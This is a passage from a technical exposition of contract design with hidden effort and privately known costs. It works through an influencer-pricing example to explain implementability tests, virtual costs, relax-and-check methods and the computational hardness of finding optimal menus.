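The proof that implementable rules are monotone compares two types at a time, so it also works when there are infinitely many types. Under an implementable rule, effort therefore never rises with cost. With four possible actions, effort can fall at most three times and is constant between falls, so the designer can describe the rule by its *breakpoints*, the costs at which the recommended effort changes.

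Suppose influencers' costs in the four-action example can be anything from $0 to $6. The brand wants ten units of effort from influencers with costs below $1, three units from those between $1 and $3, one unit from those between $3 and $5, and none from those above $5.

All the types on a step can share one contract. As with two types, contracts for the same work must pay the same on average. If the brand picks one of these contracts and gives it to every type on the step, nobody's utility changes and there are fewer ways to lie.

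### Why the two ends of a step are enough

Consider a step that recommends e units of effort for an average payment of T. A type on this step, with cost c, could instead claim to be on another step and take an action that needs γ units and pays T′ on average. The gain from doing so is

(T′ − T) + c·(e − γ).

The agent's gain from a given deviation is linear in c. If the gain isn't positive at either end of the step, it isn't positive anywhere in between, so the designer only has to check each deviation at the two ends.

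Each inner breakpoint is an endpoint of two steps, so it counts as two types with the same cost and different recommended efforts. Each could copy the other's report and effort, so neither can be better off, and a type at a breakpoint must be indifferent between the two steps. If the types above $5 get nothing, this determines every average payment: $5 for one unit, $5 + 2 × $3 = $11 for three units, and $11 + 7 × $1 = $18 for ten units.

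The brand still has to find payments for each outcome that produce these averages. It can pay $5 for the $10 outcome to get one unit, and $18 for the $30 outcome to get ten. For three units, the payments for the two outcomes must add up to $22. The payment for the $10 outcome can be at most $5, or influencers with a cost of $3 would take the three-unit contract and do one unit. The payment for the $30 outcome can be at most $18, or influencers with a cost of $1 would take it and do ten. So the brand can pay anywhere from $4 to $5 for the $10 outcome and the rest of the $22 for the $30 outcome.

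In general, a solver can find the payments. This example has four steps with two ends each. The type at each end can choose any of four contracts and four actions, which makes 128 inequalities in 12 unknown payments. Listing costs to the nearest cent would instead give 601 types and more than 1.4 million inequalities. Alon and colleagues show that the running time is polynomial in the number of actions and outcomes, even though there are infinitely many types.

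### The breakpoint version of the theorem

The test for a finite list of types is whether some deviation plan leaves the principal's records unchanged and lowers the total cost of effort. The continuous version applies the same test to a group of agents, one at each end of each step. A rule is implementable if and only if it is monotone and no such plan exists.

To write this in symbols, number the steps i = 0, 1, …, ℓ. Step i runs from cost zᵢ to cost zᵢ₊₁ and recommends action xᵢ, which takes eᵢ units of effort. Let λ(i, s, k) be the probability that the agent at the lower end of step i reports a cost on step s and takes action k, and let μ(i, s, k) be the same probability for the agent at the upper end. Each agent's probabilities add up to 1. A monotone rule fails if some plan meets both of these conditions:

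1. For every step s and outcome j, ½·Σ [λ(i, s, k) + μ(i, s, k)]·Fₖⱼ, summed over all i and k, is at least the probability of outcome j under xₛ.
2. Σ γₖ·[λ(i, s, k)·zᵢ + μ(i, s, k)·zᵢ₊₁], summed over all i, s and k, is less than Σ eᵢ·(zᵢ + zᵢ₊₁), summed over all i.

The factor of ½ is there because two honest agents report each step.

Suppose the brand wants three units from every influencer with a cost between $1 and $4, instead of between $1 and $3, and leaves the other two breakpoints alone. The new rule is monotone but fails the test. The agents at the ends of the three-unit step have costs of $1 and $4, so a version of the earlier plan works again. The $1 agent does ten units and the $4 agent does one, while everyone else is honest and obedient, and the total cost over all eight agents falls from $34 to $33.

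Neither agent has to lie in this plan, because they share a contract. The plan works whenever the upper end of the three-unit step is more than 3.5 times the lower end, the same limit as for two types who both do three units.

### Lines and curves

*Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2022) gives another test, based on how the utility from a contract varies with the agent's cost. This test explains more directly why monotonicity is no longer enough.

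When the principal can see the effort, each option on the menu gives the agent a utility that is a straight line in the agent's cost. As with a buyer, an honest agent's utility is the upper edge of these lines. Under any monotone rule, utility falls ever more slowly as the cost rises, and such a curve is always the upper edge of its own tangents. So the principal can implement the rule by offering the menu options that these tangents represent.

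When effort is hidden, an agent who takes an option also chooses how hard to work. The agent's utility from the option, as a function of type, is then the maximum of several lines, one for each action, which makes a convex curve. The honest agent's utility must be the upper edge of a set of these curves. It is still convex, but contracts cannot produce every convex function this way.

Two contracts are enough to implement the rule with breakpoints at $1, $3 and $5. Influencers with costs below $3 get $4 for the $10 outcome and $18 for the $30 outcome. The rest get $5 for the $10 outcome and nothing otherwise. The table shows the most each type can net from each contract.

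| Cost | Effort the rule asks for | Utility under the rule | Contract paying $4 and $18 | Contract paying $5 and $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | $18 | **$18** | $5 |
| $1 | 10 or 3 | $8 | **$8** | $4 |
| $2 | 3 | $5 | **$5** | $3 |
| $3 | 3 or 1 | $2 | **$2** | **$2** |
| $4 | 1 | $1 | $0 | **$1** |
| $5 | 1 or 0 | $0 | **$0** | **$0** |

Neither curve ever rises above the utility under the rule, and at every cost at least one of them touches it.

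If the three-unit step runs from $1 to $4 instead, the average payment rises to $13 for three units and $20 for ten, so each contract for the three-unit step must average $13. Here are the two closest attempts, with the entries that exceed the rule's utility in bold.

| Cost | Utility under the rule | Contract paying $6 and $20 | Contract paying $5 and $21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $20 | **$21** |
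| $1 | $10 | $10 | **$11** |
| $2 | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| $3 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| $4 | $1 | **$2** | $1 |
| $5 | $0 | **$1** | $0 |

Under a contract whose two payments differ by d, the agent does three units if the cost is between d/14 and d/4. In that range the curve is a line that falls by $3 for each extra dollar of cost, and outside it the curve bends above the line. The top of the range is always 3.5 times the bottom, so no contract's curve can follow the line all the way from $1 to $4.

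The curves bend because the agent has other actions available. If the ten-unit action didn't exist, the brand could get three units by paying only for the $30 outcome. An agent who took that contract would do three units or nothing, so the curve would be a straight line down to zero and flat after that. Curves of this kind can form the upper edge for any monotone rule. Alon and colleagues prove a general result for settings with two costly actions, which holds whenever, for each type and each action, some contract can get that type to take that action while leaving it no surplus.

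### Integral monotonicity

The same comparison of curves gives a formula. Let e(z) be the effort that the rule asks of type z. Choose a contract for each type c, and let e꜀(z) be the effort that type z would choose after taking type c's contract. A rule is implementable if and only if the designer can choose the contracts so that each type c does the recommended effort under its own contract and

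∫ from c to c′ of [e(z) − e꜀(z)] dz ≤ 0 for every other type c′.

This condition is called *integral monotonicity*. It follows from the envelope theorem, which describes how the best result someone can achieve changes when their circumstances change slightly. That result changes at the same rate as if the person kept the same choice, because slightly adjusting a choice that was already the best gains almost nothing. Here, if the cost per unit rises by a cent, an agent doing three units loses three cents. Milgrom and Segal's 2002 version puts no conditions on the set of choices, so it applies even when the agent has only a few effort levels to choose from.

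Let U(z) be the utility of an honest type z, and let u꜀(z) be the most that type z can get by taking type c's contract. Both fall at a rate equal to the effort:

U(c′) = U(c) − ∫ from c to c′ of e(z) dz

u꜀(c′) = U(c) − ∫ from c to c′ of e꜀(z) dz.

Both formulas start from U(c), because u꜀(c) = U(c). Type c′ does not gain by claiming to be type c exactly when U(c′) ≥ u꜀(c′). Subtracting one formula from the other cancels U(c) and gives the condition.

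If c′ is a lower-cost type than c, the condition requires the rule to assign the types between c′ and c at least as much total effort as they would choose under c's contract. If c′ is a higher-cost type, the rule must assign the types between them at most as much.

Under the rule that fails, a type just below $4 needs a contract with a gap of about $16 between the two payments. Anyone with a cost below about $1.14 would do ten units under that contract. Between $1 and $4, the area under the rule's effort graph is 3 × 3 = 9, and the area under the graph of the effort those types would choose under the contract is 9 + 7 × 1/7 = 10. The difference is $1, which is how much more utility a type with a cost of $1 gets from the $5 and $21 contract than from the rule. A larger gap between the payments only adds to this difference.

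Integral monotonicity implies ordinary monotonicity. For two costs a < b, every type between them would do at least e(b) units under b's contract, since lower-cost agents never work less under the same contract. Under a's contract, every such type would do at most e(a). The area under the rule's graph between a and b must therefore be at least (b − a)·e(b) and at most (b − a)·e(a), so e(b) can't exceed e(a). If the principal can see the effort, e꜀(z) is always e(c), and any monotone rule satisfies integral monotonicity.

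### Small lies and large ones

The formula for U on its own only rules out gains from small lies. Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, proves that a formula of this kind is equivalent to a first-order condition, which concerns small changes in the agent's choice. Adding monotonicity also rules out gains from large lies in Myerson's setting, but not when effort is hidden.

Suppose the brand gives each type on the three-unit step from $1 to $4 its own contract. Each contract pays $13 on average for three units, and the gap between its two payments is five times the reported cost. Every type obeys its own contract, and a small lie changes neither the effort nor the average payment. But an influencer with a cost of $1 who claims a cost above $2.80 gets a gap of more than $14 and does ten units instead of three. If the claimed cost is $4, the contract pays either $3 or $23, and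 the influencer nets $13 by doing ten units, compared with $10 from reporting honestly.

Sinander also extends the result that every increasing rule is implementable to cases in which the designer allocates something other than a quantity. For example, a seller of information can implement any rule that gives more informative data to higher types. A similar result holds for contracts if the gap between the payments is treated as the thing being allocated. A wider gap is worth more to agents with low costs, because they work harder and reach the $30 outcome more often. By adding a suitable fixed payment to each contract, the brand can therefore implement any rule under which the gap never widens as the cost rises. The three-unit step from $1 to $4 needs a gap of at most $14 at the lower end and at least $16 at the upper end, so the gap would have to widen.

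### What survives of the payment and revenue formulas

Myerson's payment identity still holds when effort is hidden. Its proof uses only the constraints against an agent who lies about the cost and then does the work recommended for the reported cost, and hiding the effort doesn't remove any of these. If C is the highest possible cost, every contract that implements the rule satisfies

T(c) = c·e(c) + ∫ from c to C of e(z) dz + U(C).

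Under the rule with breakpoints at $1, $3 and $5, an influencer with a cost of $2 receives 2 × 3 + (3 × 1 + 1 × 2) = $11, as before.

The identity gives the average payment for the recommended effort but not the payment for each outcome, so it fixes less than it does in an auction. For example, the brand can get three units by paying either $4 and $18 or $5 and $17. Revenue equivalence also still holds, because any two menus that implement the same rule and leave the highest-cost type with the same utility have the same average cost to the principal.

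The virtual-cost formula also survives, with one extra term. If R(c) is the expected reward from the action recommended to type c, and φ(c) is the virtual cost, then

expected revenue = average of [R(c) − φ(c)·e(c)] − U(C).

With costs uniform between $0 and $6, the virtual cost is 2c, and the formula gives the principal an expected profit of $6.67 from the same rule. Averaging the profit over types directly gives the same answer. The principal keeps 30 − 18 = $12 from a sixth of the types, 20 − 11 = $9 from a third, 10 − 5 = $5 from another third, and nothing from the rest.

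When the principal can see the effort, it can set U(C) to zero for any monotone rule. When the effort is hidden, some rules can be implemented only if U(C) is positive, as with the payment that kept the $1.20 type idle. Suppose costs are uniform between $0 and $2, and the brand wants ten units from influencers with costs below $1 and nothing from the others. By the payment identity, the brand must pay 10 + U(C) for the $30 outcome. An influencer with a cost of $1 could take that contract, do three units and be paid half the time, netting 2 + U(C)/2. By reporting honestly, the same influencer would get U(C), so U(C) must be at least $4. The brand must pay at least $14 for the $30 outcome and at least $4 to each influencer who does nothing.

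The average of R(c) − φ(c)·e(c) is $10 for this rule, which is what the brand would earn if it could see the effort. With hidden effort it earns an average of $6, because it keeps $16 from half of the influencers and loses $4 on the other half.

The $4 is necessary because of limited liability. If the brand could fine the agent $4 for the $10 outcome, as in the case of a known cost, it could pay only $10 for the $30 outcome and earn $10 again. The curve for a contract that pays only for the $30 outcome has a tail, where the agent does three units and still gets paid half the time. Because the brand can't lower the tail with a fine, it has to raise the utility of the idle types until the tail no longer rises above that level.

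The rule with breakpoints at $1, $3 and $5 needs no payment to idle types, because its three-unit and one-unit steps give the types above $1 more than the tail offers. Whether U(C) can be zero depends on the rule, so a designer can't set it to zero before choosing the rule, as Myerson's method does.

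## Finding the best contract by ignoring the hidden action and then checking

A principal can use Myerson's relax-and-check procedure to look for the most profitable contract without testing every monotone rule. When effort is hidden, expected revenue is still the average of R(c) − φ(c)·e(c), minus the utility U(C) of the highest-cost type. So the principal can choose a rule as if effort were visible, then check whether it can still be implemented when effort is hidden.

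1. Compute the virtual cost φ(c), and iron it if it ever falls.
2. For each type, choose the action with the highest expected reward minus virtual cost times effort.
3. Run the breakpoint test on this rule, looking for the payments with the lowest average.
4. If those payments leave the highest-cost type with no surplus, stop, because no other contract earns more.

The check can fail in two ways. Either no payments implement the rule, or all the payments that implement it leave the highest-cost type with a surplus.

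### Why the answer is an upper limit

Every implementable rule is monotone, and U(C) can't be negative because an agent can always do nothing. So no contract earns more than the best monotone rule would earn if effort were visible and U(C) were 0. Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* that this limit also covers menus that include lotteries.

The limit is useful even when the check fails. The menu paying $14 or $4 earned the brand 50 cents less on average than it would have earned if it could see the effort. The brand therefore knows that no other menu can beat this one by more than 50 cents on average, without examining any others.

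### Uniform costs

If costs are uniform between 0 and C, the virtual cost is 2c. Step 2 then maximises Rᵢ − 2c·γᵢ, which is twice Rᵢ/2 − c·γᵢ, the utility of an agent who receives half of the reward. That agent therefore chooses the recommended action without further incentive, so the principal can offer everyone half of the reward without asking about costs.

In the four-action example with costs uniform between $0 and $10, the brand pays $5 for the $10 outcome and $15 for the $30 outcome.

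| Cost per unit | Share of types | Effort | Average payment | Brand keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/7 (about $0.71) | 7.1% | 10 | $15 | $15 |
| 5/7 to $2.50 | 17.9% | 3 | $10 | $10 |
| $2.50 to $5 | 25% | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| Above $5 | 50% | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The brand earns about $4.11 on average. Types above $5 do nothing and get nothing, so U(C) is zero and the contract reaches the limit. The brand would earn no more if it could observe the effort.

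The rule only just passes, though, because the types who do three units have costs from 5/7 to 2.5, a ratio of exactly 3.5, which is the largest any contract allows.

Alon and colleagues first proved the uniform result in 2021 without using the half share. If the rule from step 2 failed the test, some deviation plan for the agents at the ends of the steps would leave the principal's records unchanged and lower the total cost of effort. The principal could then change the rule so that an equally narrow range of types next to each end takes the plan's actions. Because costs are uniform, these ranges are equally likely, so the expected reward wouldn't fall. The total cost of effort would fall, and so would the total virtual cost, which is twice as large. The new rule would therefore beat the one from step 2, which was already the best.

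This proof requires that a plan with a lower total cost also has a lower total virtual cost. The 2021 paper shows that this can fail when costs are exponential with a mean of $1, so that φ(c) = c + eᶜ − 1. Suppose the $1 type does seven units and the $2 type does one, at a total cost of $9. If they did two and three units instead, the total cost would fall to $8, but the total virtual cost would rise from 27.4 to 30.6. A cheaper plan is therefore not necessarily a better rule. This leaves a gap in the proof but doesn't show that the method fails for exponential costs.

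The half share is a special case. If the virtual cost is any fixed multiple of the cost, an agent whose share is the reciprocal of that multiple makes the choices that step 2 recommends. For example, if the chance of a cost below c is (c/C)², the virtual cost is 1.5c and the share is two thirds.

### When the highest-cost type also works

A single share of the reward is the best contract only if step 2 assigns no work to the highest-cost type. The 2021 theorem made the stronger assumption that every action would cost this type more than the action's expected reward. In the four-action example, costs have to go above $10 to meet that assumption, but costs up to $5 are enough for the result in the 2023 paper.

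Suppose costs are uniform between $0 and $2. The highest-cost type now does three units and would net $4 from the half-share contract. The brand can take $4 off each payment, leaving $1 for the $10 outcome and $11 for the $30 outcome. Nobody's choice changes, the highest-cost type breaks even, and the brand earns $15.79 on average, which is the limit. So the check can succeed here too, although the contract is no longer a plain share.

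If costs run only up to 50 cents, the brand can't reach the limit, which is $25 because Step 2 assigns ten units to every type. The half-share contract leaves the highest-cost type $10, and the brand can't deduct that amount because one of the payments is only $5. The cheapest way to get ten units from everyone is to pay $7 for the $30 outcome, which leaves the highest-cost type $2 and the brand $23.

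The brand can do better than the rule from step 2 by paying $6.50 for the $30 outcome instead. About 7% of types then drop to three units, but the brand saves 50 cents on each of the others and earns $23.02 on average. When the highest-cost type's surplus depends on the rule, the principal has to account for that surplus in choosing the rule.

### A regular distribution for which no payments work

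In 2021, Alon and colleagues asked whether the method works for every regular distribution, perhaps with an extra assumption about the actions. They suggested *diminishing marginal returns*, meaning that each step up in effort adds less reward per unit of effort than the step before. The 2023 paper gives a counterexample with a regular distribution and diminishing marginal returns.

It changes the four-action example slightly, with efforts of 0, 1, 3 and 5.5 units and outcomes worth $0, $100 and $300. As before, three units of effort give an even chance of $100 or $300, so the expected rewards for the four actions are $0, $100, $200 and $300. The extra reward per extra unit of effort falls from $100 to $50 to $40, so returns diminish.

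Costs lie between $0 and $10, but most are below $1. The density is constant within each of three ranges. It is highest below $1, 40 times lower between $1 and $4, and half that above $4.

| Cost per unit | Share of types | Virtual cost | Effort from step 2 | Payment if effort were visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | 87.0% | 0 to 2 | 5.5 | $19.50 |
| $1 to $4 | 6.5% | 41 to 47 | 3 | $17 |
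| $4 to $9 | 5.4% | 90 to 100 | 1 | $9 |
| $9 to $10 | 1.1% | 100 to 102 | 0 | $0 |

The virtual cost never falls, so the distribution is regular and the rule is monotone. But the types from $1 to $4 all do three units, and the highest of these costs is 4 times the lowest. The formula for how different two types can be gives a maximum ratio of (5.5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1.25, so no payments can implement the rule.

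Regularity and diminishing returns together are therefore not enough. The loss in this example is small, however. The brand would earn $260.79 on average if it could see the effort, and it earns $260.45 under the best rule without lotteries. That rule comes from choosing the breakpoints again with the 1.25 limit imposed, which leaves the three-unit step running only from $2.67 to $3.33. A single contract implements it, paying $9 for the $100 outcome and $22.33 for the $300 outcome.

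### How fast the virtual cost has to rise

In the counterexample, step 2 assigns three units to types whose virtual cost is between $40 and $50, the extra rewards per unit on either side of that action. In the original four-action example, the corresponding range is 10/7 to 5. Dividing the top of each range by the bottom gives 1.25 and 3.5, which equal the limits on how different two types can be while sharing the action.

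This happens because the middle action has the same outcome probabilities as a gamble between its neighbours, so its expected reward is the same weighted average of theirs. The gamble's odds and the three effort levels therefore determine both the range of virtual costs and the limit on sharing.

The virtual cost can grow by at most a factor of 1.25 across this step, and payments exist only if the cost itself grows by no more than that. When costs are uniform starting at zero, the virtual cost is proportional to the cost, which is why the original example only just passes the check. In the counterexample, the cost quadruples while the virtual cost rises only from 41 to 47, so it fails the check.

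The comparison also shows that, for any set of actions, the rule from step 2 can be implemented if φ(c)/c never falls as c rises. One way is to pay type c the share c/φ(c) of the reward, plus or minus a fixed amount that brings the average payment to the required level.

- Type c obeys. Maximising this share of the reward minus the cost of effort is the same as maximising reward minus virtual cost times effort.
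- A type z who takes this contract behaves like an agent with a virtual cost of z·φ(c)/c. If z is below c, this is at least φ(z), so z works no more than under the rule. If z is above c, z works no less.

These are the two requirements of integral monotonicity, so the rule is implementable.

Exponentially distributed costs meet the condition. In the original four-action example, with a mean cost of $1, the three-unit step runs from about $0.60 to $1.50. The ratio of its endpoints is 2.5, below the limit of 3.5. Uniformly distributed costs that start above zero also meet the condition. For example, if costs range from $1 to some maximum, φ(c) = 2c − 1, so φ(c)/c = 2 − 1/c, which rises with c.

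The fixed amounts in these contracts are often fines, which limited liability forbids. The condition therefore guarantees that the rule is implementable, but the principal still has to check that U(C) can be zero.

### Outcomes that identify the action

In some settings, any monotone rule is implementable, so the difficulty does not arise for any distribution. One such setting has two costly actions, provided that for each type and action, some contract can induce that action without leaving a surplus. Alon and colleagues prove that the best monotone rule then gives the best contract.

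This proviso matters only for the harder action. The check uses the outcome that is the strongest evidence of that action. Its probability under the easier action, divided by its probability under the harder one, must be no larger than the easier effort divided by the harder effort. If the two actions take three and ten units, the limit is 0.3. In the four-action example, three units bring in $30 half the time, so the three-unit and ten-unit actions fail the check. They would pass if three units brought in $30 at most 30% of the time.

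The same paper notes that the result extends to any number of actions if, for each action, a single outcome is the strongest evidence for it against every other action. The contract for an action then pays only for that outcome. An agent who works harder than the principal recommends gets no better chance of payment for the extra effort. Working less lowers that chance so much that idling is at least as good as that lower effort.

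Three units of effort have no such outcome in either version of the four-action example, because the high reward is the best evidence that the agent did three units rather than one, while the low reward is the best evidence that the agent did three units rather than the maximum. The counterexample meets the no-surplus condition for every action and still fails, so it must violate this second condition.

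All these results also assume that the principal can recognise an idle agent by the $0 outcome. Without that assumption, problems can arise even with two actions. Suppose working instead of idling costs the agent an amount drawn uniformly between $0 and $10 and raises the expected reward by $10. If the principal could see the work, step 2 would have every type with a cost below $5 work for $5.

Now suppose the best evidence of work is an outcome only five times as likely when the agent works. To make working pay $5 more than idling on average, the principal has to pay an average of $6.25 to agents who work and $1.25 to agents who idle. Compared with paying nothing, the principal gains $1.25 on average, half of the $2.50 it would gain if it could see the work. Lowering the difference in average pay from $5 to $3.75 raises the gain to about $1.41.

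*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) studies an agent with a private cost and two actions. It shows that the principal's problem reduces to choosing one number, the difference in average payment between the actions. For each difference, a linear programme finds the cheapest contract that produces it. The principal can therefore include the cost of hidden effort from the start and skip the check.

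### Solving the two problems one after the other

Ignoring hidden effort is a poor starting point when the agent is risk-averse. Such an agent wants compensation for payments that vary, so incentives cost the principal something even when the type is known. Chade and Swinkels include this cost in a method they call *decoupling*:

1. For each type, effort and level of utility, find the cheapest contract that induces the effort, considering only small changes of effort by the agent.
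2. Treat the resulting cost as the principal's cost in a problem with private types and visible effort, and choose the effort for each type.
3. Give each type the contract from step 1 for its effort and utility.

Chade, Swinkels and Henrique Castro-Pires published the method in 2024, along with an algorithm that computes the solution. Like the simpler shortcut, decoupling leaves out some of the agent's options, so the principal has to check the result. The model assumes that effort can take any value in a range, that better signals are stronger evidence of more effort, and that more able agents have a lower cost and a lower marginal cost of effort.

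Castro-Pires, Chade and Swinkels, in *Online Appendix for “Disentangling Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection”*, prove that the menu is incentive compatible if three conditions hold:

- no agent gains from a small change in effort or a small lie;
- a more able agent faces a marginal cost of effort at least as high as a less able one, each at their recommended effort;
- under each contract, extra effort raises the agent's expected utility from pay by less and less.

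The proof compares each double deviation with a lie followed by obedience. Suppose an agent claims to be less able and then works harder than the principal recommends for the claimed type. By the third condition, the contract pays no more for each extra unit of effort than that unit would cost the claimed type at the recommended effort. For some type between the claimed and true types, the principal recommends the higher effort, and by the second condition that type's contract rewards effort at least as strongly. The agent would do at least as well by claiming to be that type and obeying, and Step 2 showed that the agent gains nothing from such a lie.

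The second condition is easy to check by computer. The online appendix describes solving the problem for 101 equally spaced types and then checking that the marginal costs rise from one type to the next. Where the condition is also necessary, the principal can impose it in step 2. The solution may then need ironing, which gives a range of types the same marginal incentive under different contracts. Chade and Swinkels also prove that decoupling works whenever the agent's alternative to the job is attractive enough.

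A risk-neutral example connects this condition to the earlier one. Suppose the agent chooses the chance p of a success worth $100, at a cost of c·p²/2. Step 2 sets p = 100/φ(c). The agent chooses this p if the bonus for success equals the marginal cost c·p, which is 100·c/φ(c). The condition requires more able agents to face a higher marginal cost, so the bonus must never rise with c. Equivalently, φ(c)/c must never fall.

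If c is uniform between $100 and $200, φ(c) = 2c − 100. The bonus falls from $100 for the lowest-cost type to $66.67 for the highest, so the rule passes the check. The principal earns the limit, about $27.47 on average, provided it can charge the agent for the contract. The highest-cost type has to pay a fee of $11.11, which it would otherwise keep as surplus.

Limited liability rules out the fee, which changes the best contract. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022), in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard*, show that when risk-neutral agents have limited liability and there are only two possible outputs, the best menu has one contract for everybody. This holds whatever private information the agents have about their costs and chances of success. In this example that contract is a $50 bonus for success, which earns the principal about $17.33 on average. That is more than a third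 below the limit, even though the rule from step 2 passed the test for implementability.

Alon and colleagues extend the single-contract result to their model. The best contract pays only for the higher reward if there are two possible rewards besides the $0 outcome for idling and the agent has a zero-effort action that doesn't count as idling.

### When the agent can choose the risk

An agent who picks from a fixed list of actions must accept the gamble that comes with each one. In *Who and How?*, Castro-Pires and colleagues let the agent choose any probabilities for the outcomes, and find that the answer depends on whether gambles take more or less effort than certain outcomes.

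If the agent is risk-neutral and a gamble always takes more effort than the certain outcome with the same average, the best menu gives each type an output target and pays only if the agent reaches it. Agents hit their targets for certain, so the principal would notice any other choice, and hiding the action makes no difference. The rule is implementable if the targets never fall as ability rises, which regularity guarantees. The same kind of menu is best for risk-averse agents, who also prefer to avoid gambles.

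If gambles take less effort, the agent produces only the best and worst outcomes, and each contract is a base payment plus a bonus for the best outcome. More able agents then have to receive larger bonuses. The rule with a 50% and a 45% chance of success failed this condition.

Even here, we can sometimes find the best contract by ignoring that effort is hidden. Castro-Pires and colleagues give conditions under which the principal offers only a fixed wage and a contract that pays solely for the best outcome. Less able agents take the wage and always produce the worst outcome, while more able agents take the other contract and always produce the best one. Each group's outcome is again predictable, so the principal can detect any deviation.

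*Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) considers two levels of ability and gives conditions under which the principal does best by offering both types the same contract. Each type then works until its marginal cost equals the common bonus, so the two types produce different results without the principal having to tell them apart.

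## Computing the best contract, or settling for a simple one

When the relax-and-check method fails, the principal can still find the best menu by brute force. Every implementable rule is monotone, so the principal can list the monotone rules, solve a linear programme for the cheapest payments that implement each one, and keep the most profitable rule. Alon and colleagues proposed this method in 2021 for a finite list of types.

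### Listing the rules

The four-action example with costs of $1 and $4 has ten monotone rules. The table shows what the brand earns on average from each rule at the cheapest payments, if the two types are equally likely.

| Effort from $1 type | Effort from $4 type | Earnings, effort hidden | Earnings, effort visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 0 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| 3 | 0 | $8.50 | $8.50 |
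| 10 | 0 | $8 | $10 |
| 1 | 1 | $6 | $6 |
| 3 | 1 | $10 | $10 |
| 10 | 1 | **$11** | **$11.50** |
| 3 | 3 | impossible | $8 |
| 10 | 3 | $9 | $9.50 |
| 10 | 10 | −$26 | −$10 |

The best rule is the one that the menu paying $14 or $4 implements.

To get three units from the $1 type and one from the $4 type, the brand has to pay the $4 type $4. The $1 type could take that contract and net $3, so it must get at least $6 on average for its three units. Payments of $4 and $8 for the two outcomes are enough, because the $4 gap is just large enough to keep the $1 type from doing only one unit. The brand keeps $14 from the $1 type and $6 from the $4 type, the same as it would earn if it could see the effort.

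Getting ten units from the $1 type and three from the $4 type costs the brand more when effort is hidden. The $1 type could net $10 from the $4 type's contract, which pays $4 and $20, so the brand has to pay it $20 for its ten units. If the brand could see effort, the $1 type would have to do three units under that contract and would net only $9.

The brand's earnings with visible effort are upper limits on its earnings with hidden effort, so they can shorten the search. The brand starts with the rule that has the highest limit, $11.50, and solves its linear programme, which gives $11. No other rule has a limit above $10, so the brand can stop there.

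The best rule depends on how common each type is. If a share p of influencers has a cost of $1, the rule above earns 6 + 10p. Asking the types for ten and three units earns 8 + 2p, which is more if p is below ¼. Asking for three units from the $1 type and nothing from the other earns 17p, which is more if p is above 6/7.

With 100 types and four actions, a computer can solve a linear programme for each of the 176,851 monotone rules. With eleven actions instead of four, there are about 47 trillion rules. For any fixed number of actions, the number of rules is polynomial in the number of types, but each extra action raises the degree of the polynomial. The search is also manageable when there are few types. For example, two types and 1,000 actions give 500,500 monotone rules. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently*, show that a small, fixed number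 of types allows a polynomial-time algorithm even if each type has several private numbers.

### Why one private number can be as hard as many

In 2021, Alon and colleagues asked whether a fast algorithm exists for any number of actions. Auction problems are usually much easier when each bidder has only one private number, which gave reason to hope for one. Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* that hidden actions remove this advantage. They convert any contract problem in which each type has its own costs and outcome probabilities into one in which only the cost per unit of effort is private. Any good solution to the new problem converts back into a nearly equally good solution to the original.

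We put every type's actions on one common list and scale them so that each type wants to take only its own. Suppose there are two types and we scale by a factor of 1,000.

- Type 1 has a cost of $1,000 per unit of effort, and type 2 has a cost of $1,000,000.
- Type 1's actions keep their outcomes, but with probabilities 1,000 times smaller. A new, worthless outcome takes up the rest. The effort is the original cost divided by a million.
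- For type 2's actions, the probabilities are a million times smaller, and the effort is the original cost divided by a trillion.

Let P be the average payment for an action in the original problem, and let c be the action's cost. The table shows each type's net payoff from each kind of action.

| | One of type 1's actions | One of type 2's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | (P − c)/1,000 | P/1,000,000 − c/1,000,000,000 |
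| Type 2 | P/1,000 − c | (P − c)/1,000,000 |

Each type's net payoff from its own actions is a scaled-down version of its payoff in the original problem, so it ranks those actions as before. If type 2 takes one of type 1's actions, its cost of effort far exceeds the payment, while type 1 earns almost nothing from taking one of type 2's. The new problem also makes type 2 more common, to make up for the smaller profit from each type 2 agent. A type that nets close to nothing from its own actions may still take one of the other type's actions, and much of the proof deals with this case.

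This is consistent with the result for a few actions, because a problem with n actions and K types turns into one with nK + 1 actions and K + 1 types. Four actions and 100 types become 401 actions, which is too many for listing the monotone rules to work.

The reduction carries over the known hardness results for several private numbers. For any fixed fraction, however small, it is NP-hard to find a menu guaranteed to earn that fraction of the best menu's profit. When there are K types, no fast algorithm for finding a single contract can guarantee much more than 1/K of the best profit, unless P = NP. Both results hold even for regular distributions, so the condition that makes Myerson's auction easy to compute doesn't help here.

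When there are few actions, the problem is easier if the agent's private information is a single number. As Alon and colleagues note, Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang showed in 2021 that if the outcome probabilities are private, the problem is hard even with a fixed number of actions. A 2022 paper by Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti strengthened this result by showing that it is hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best menu's profit, even with only four outcomes.

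Having only one private number also helps if the principal accepts a profit within a fixed amount of the best, rather than within a fixed fraction. In the scaled problems above, profits are so small that a principal who pays nothing comes within a fraction of a cent of the best. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2025) gives an algorithm for the best single contract that sorts agents into buckets by cost. Agents with similar costs respond similarly to the same contract, so the algorithm can treat each bucket as one type. The number of buckets depends only on the accuracy the principal wants, but the running time rises steeply as buckets are added. With 20 actions and k buckets it is on the order of 20ᵏ, which is about 3 million for five buckets and 10 trillion for ten. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid a steep rise of this kind unless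 P = NP. With several private numbers the bucket method fails, because two types with similar costs may respond quite differently.

Their paper also covers a principal who doesn't know the distribution of costs and has to learn it by offering contracts to one agent after another. After T agents, the total shortfall from the best contract is at most on the order of T^¾, so the average shortfall per agent goes to zero as T grows.

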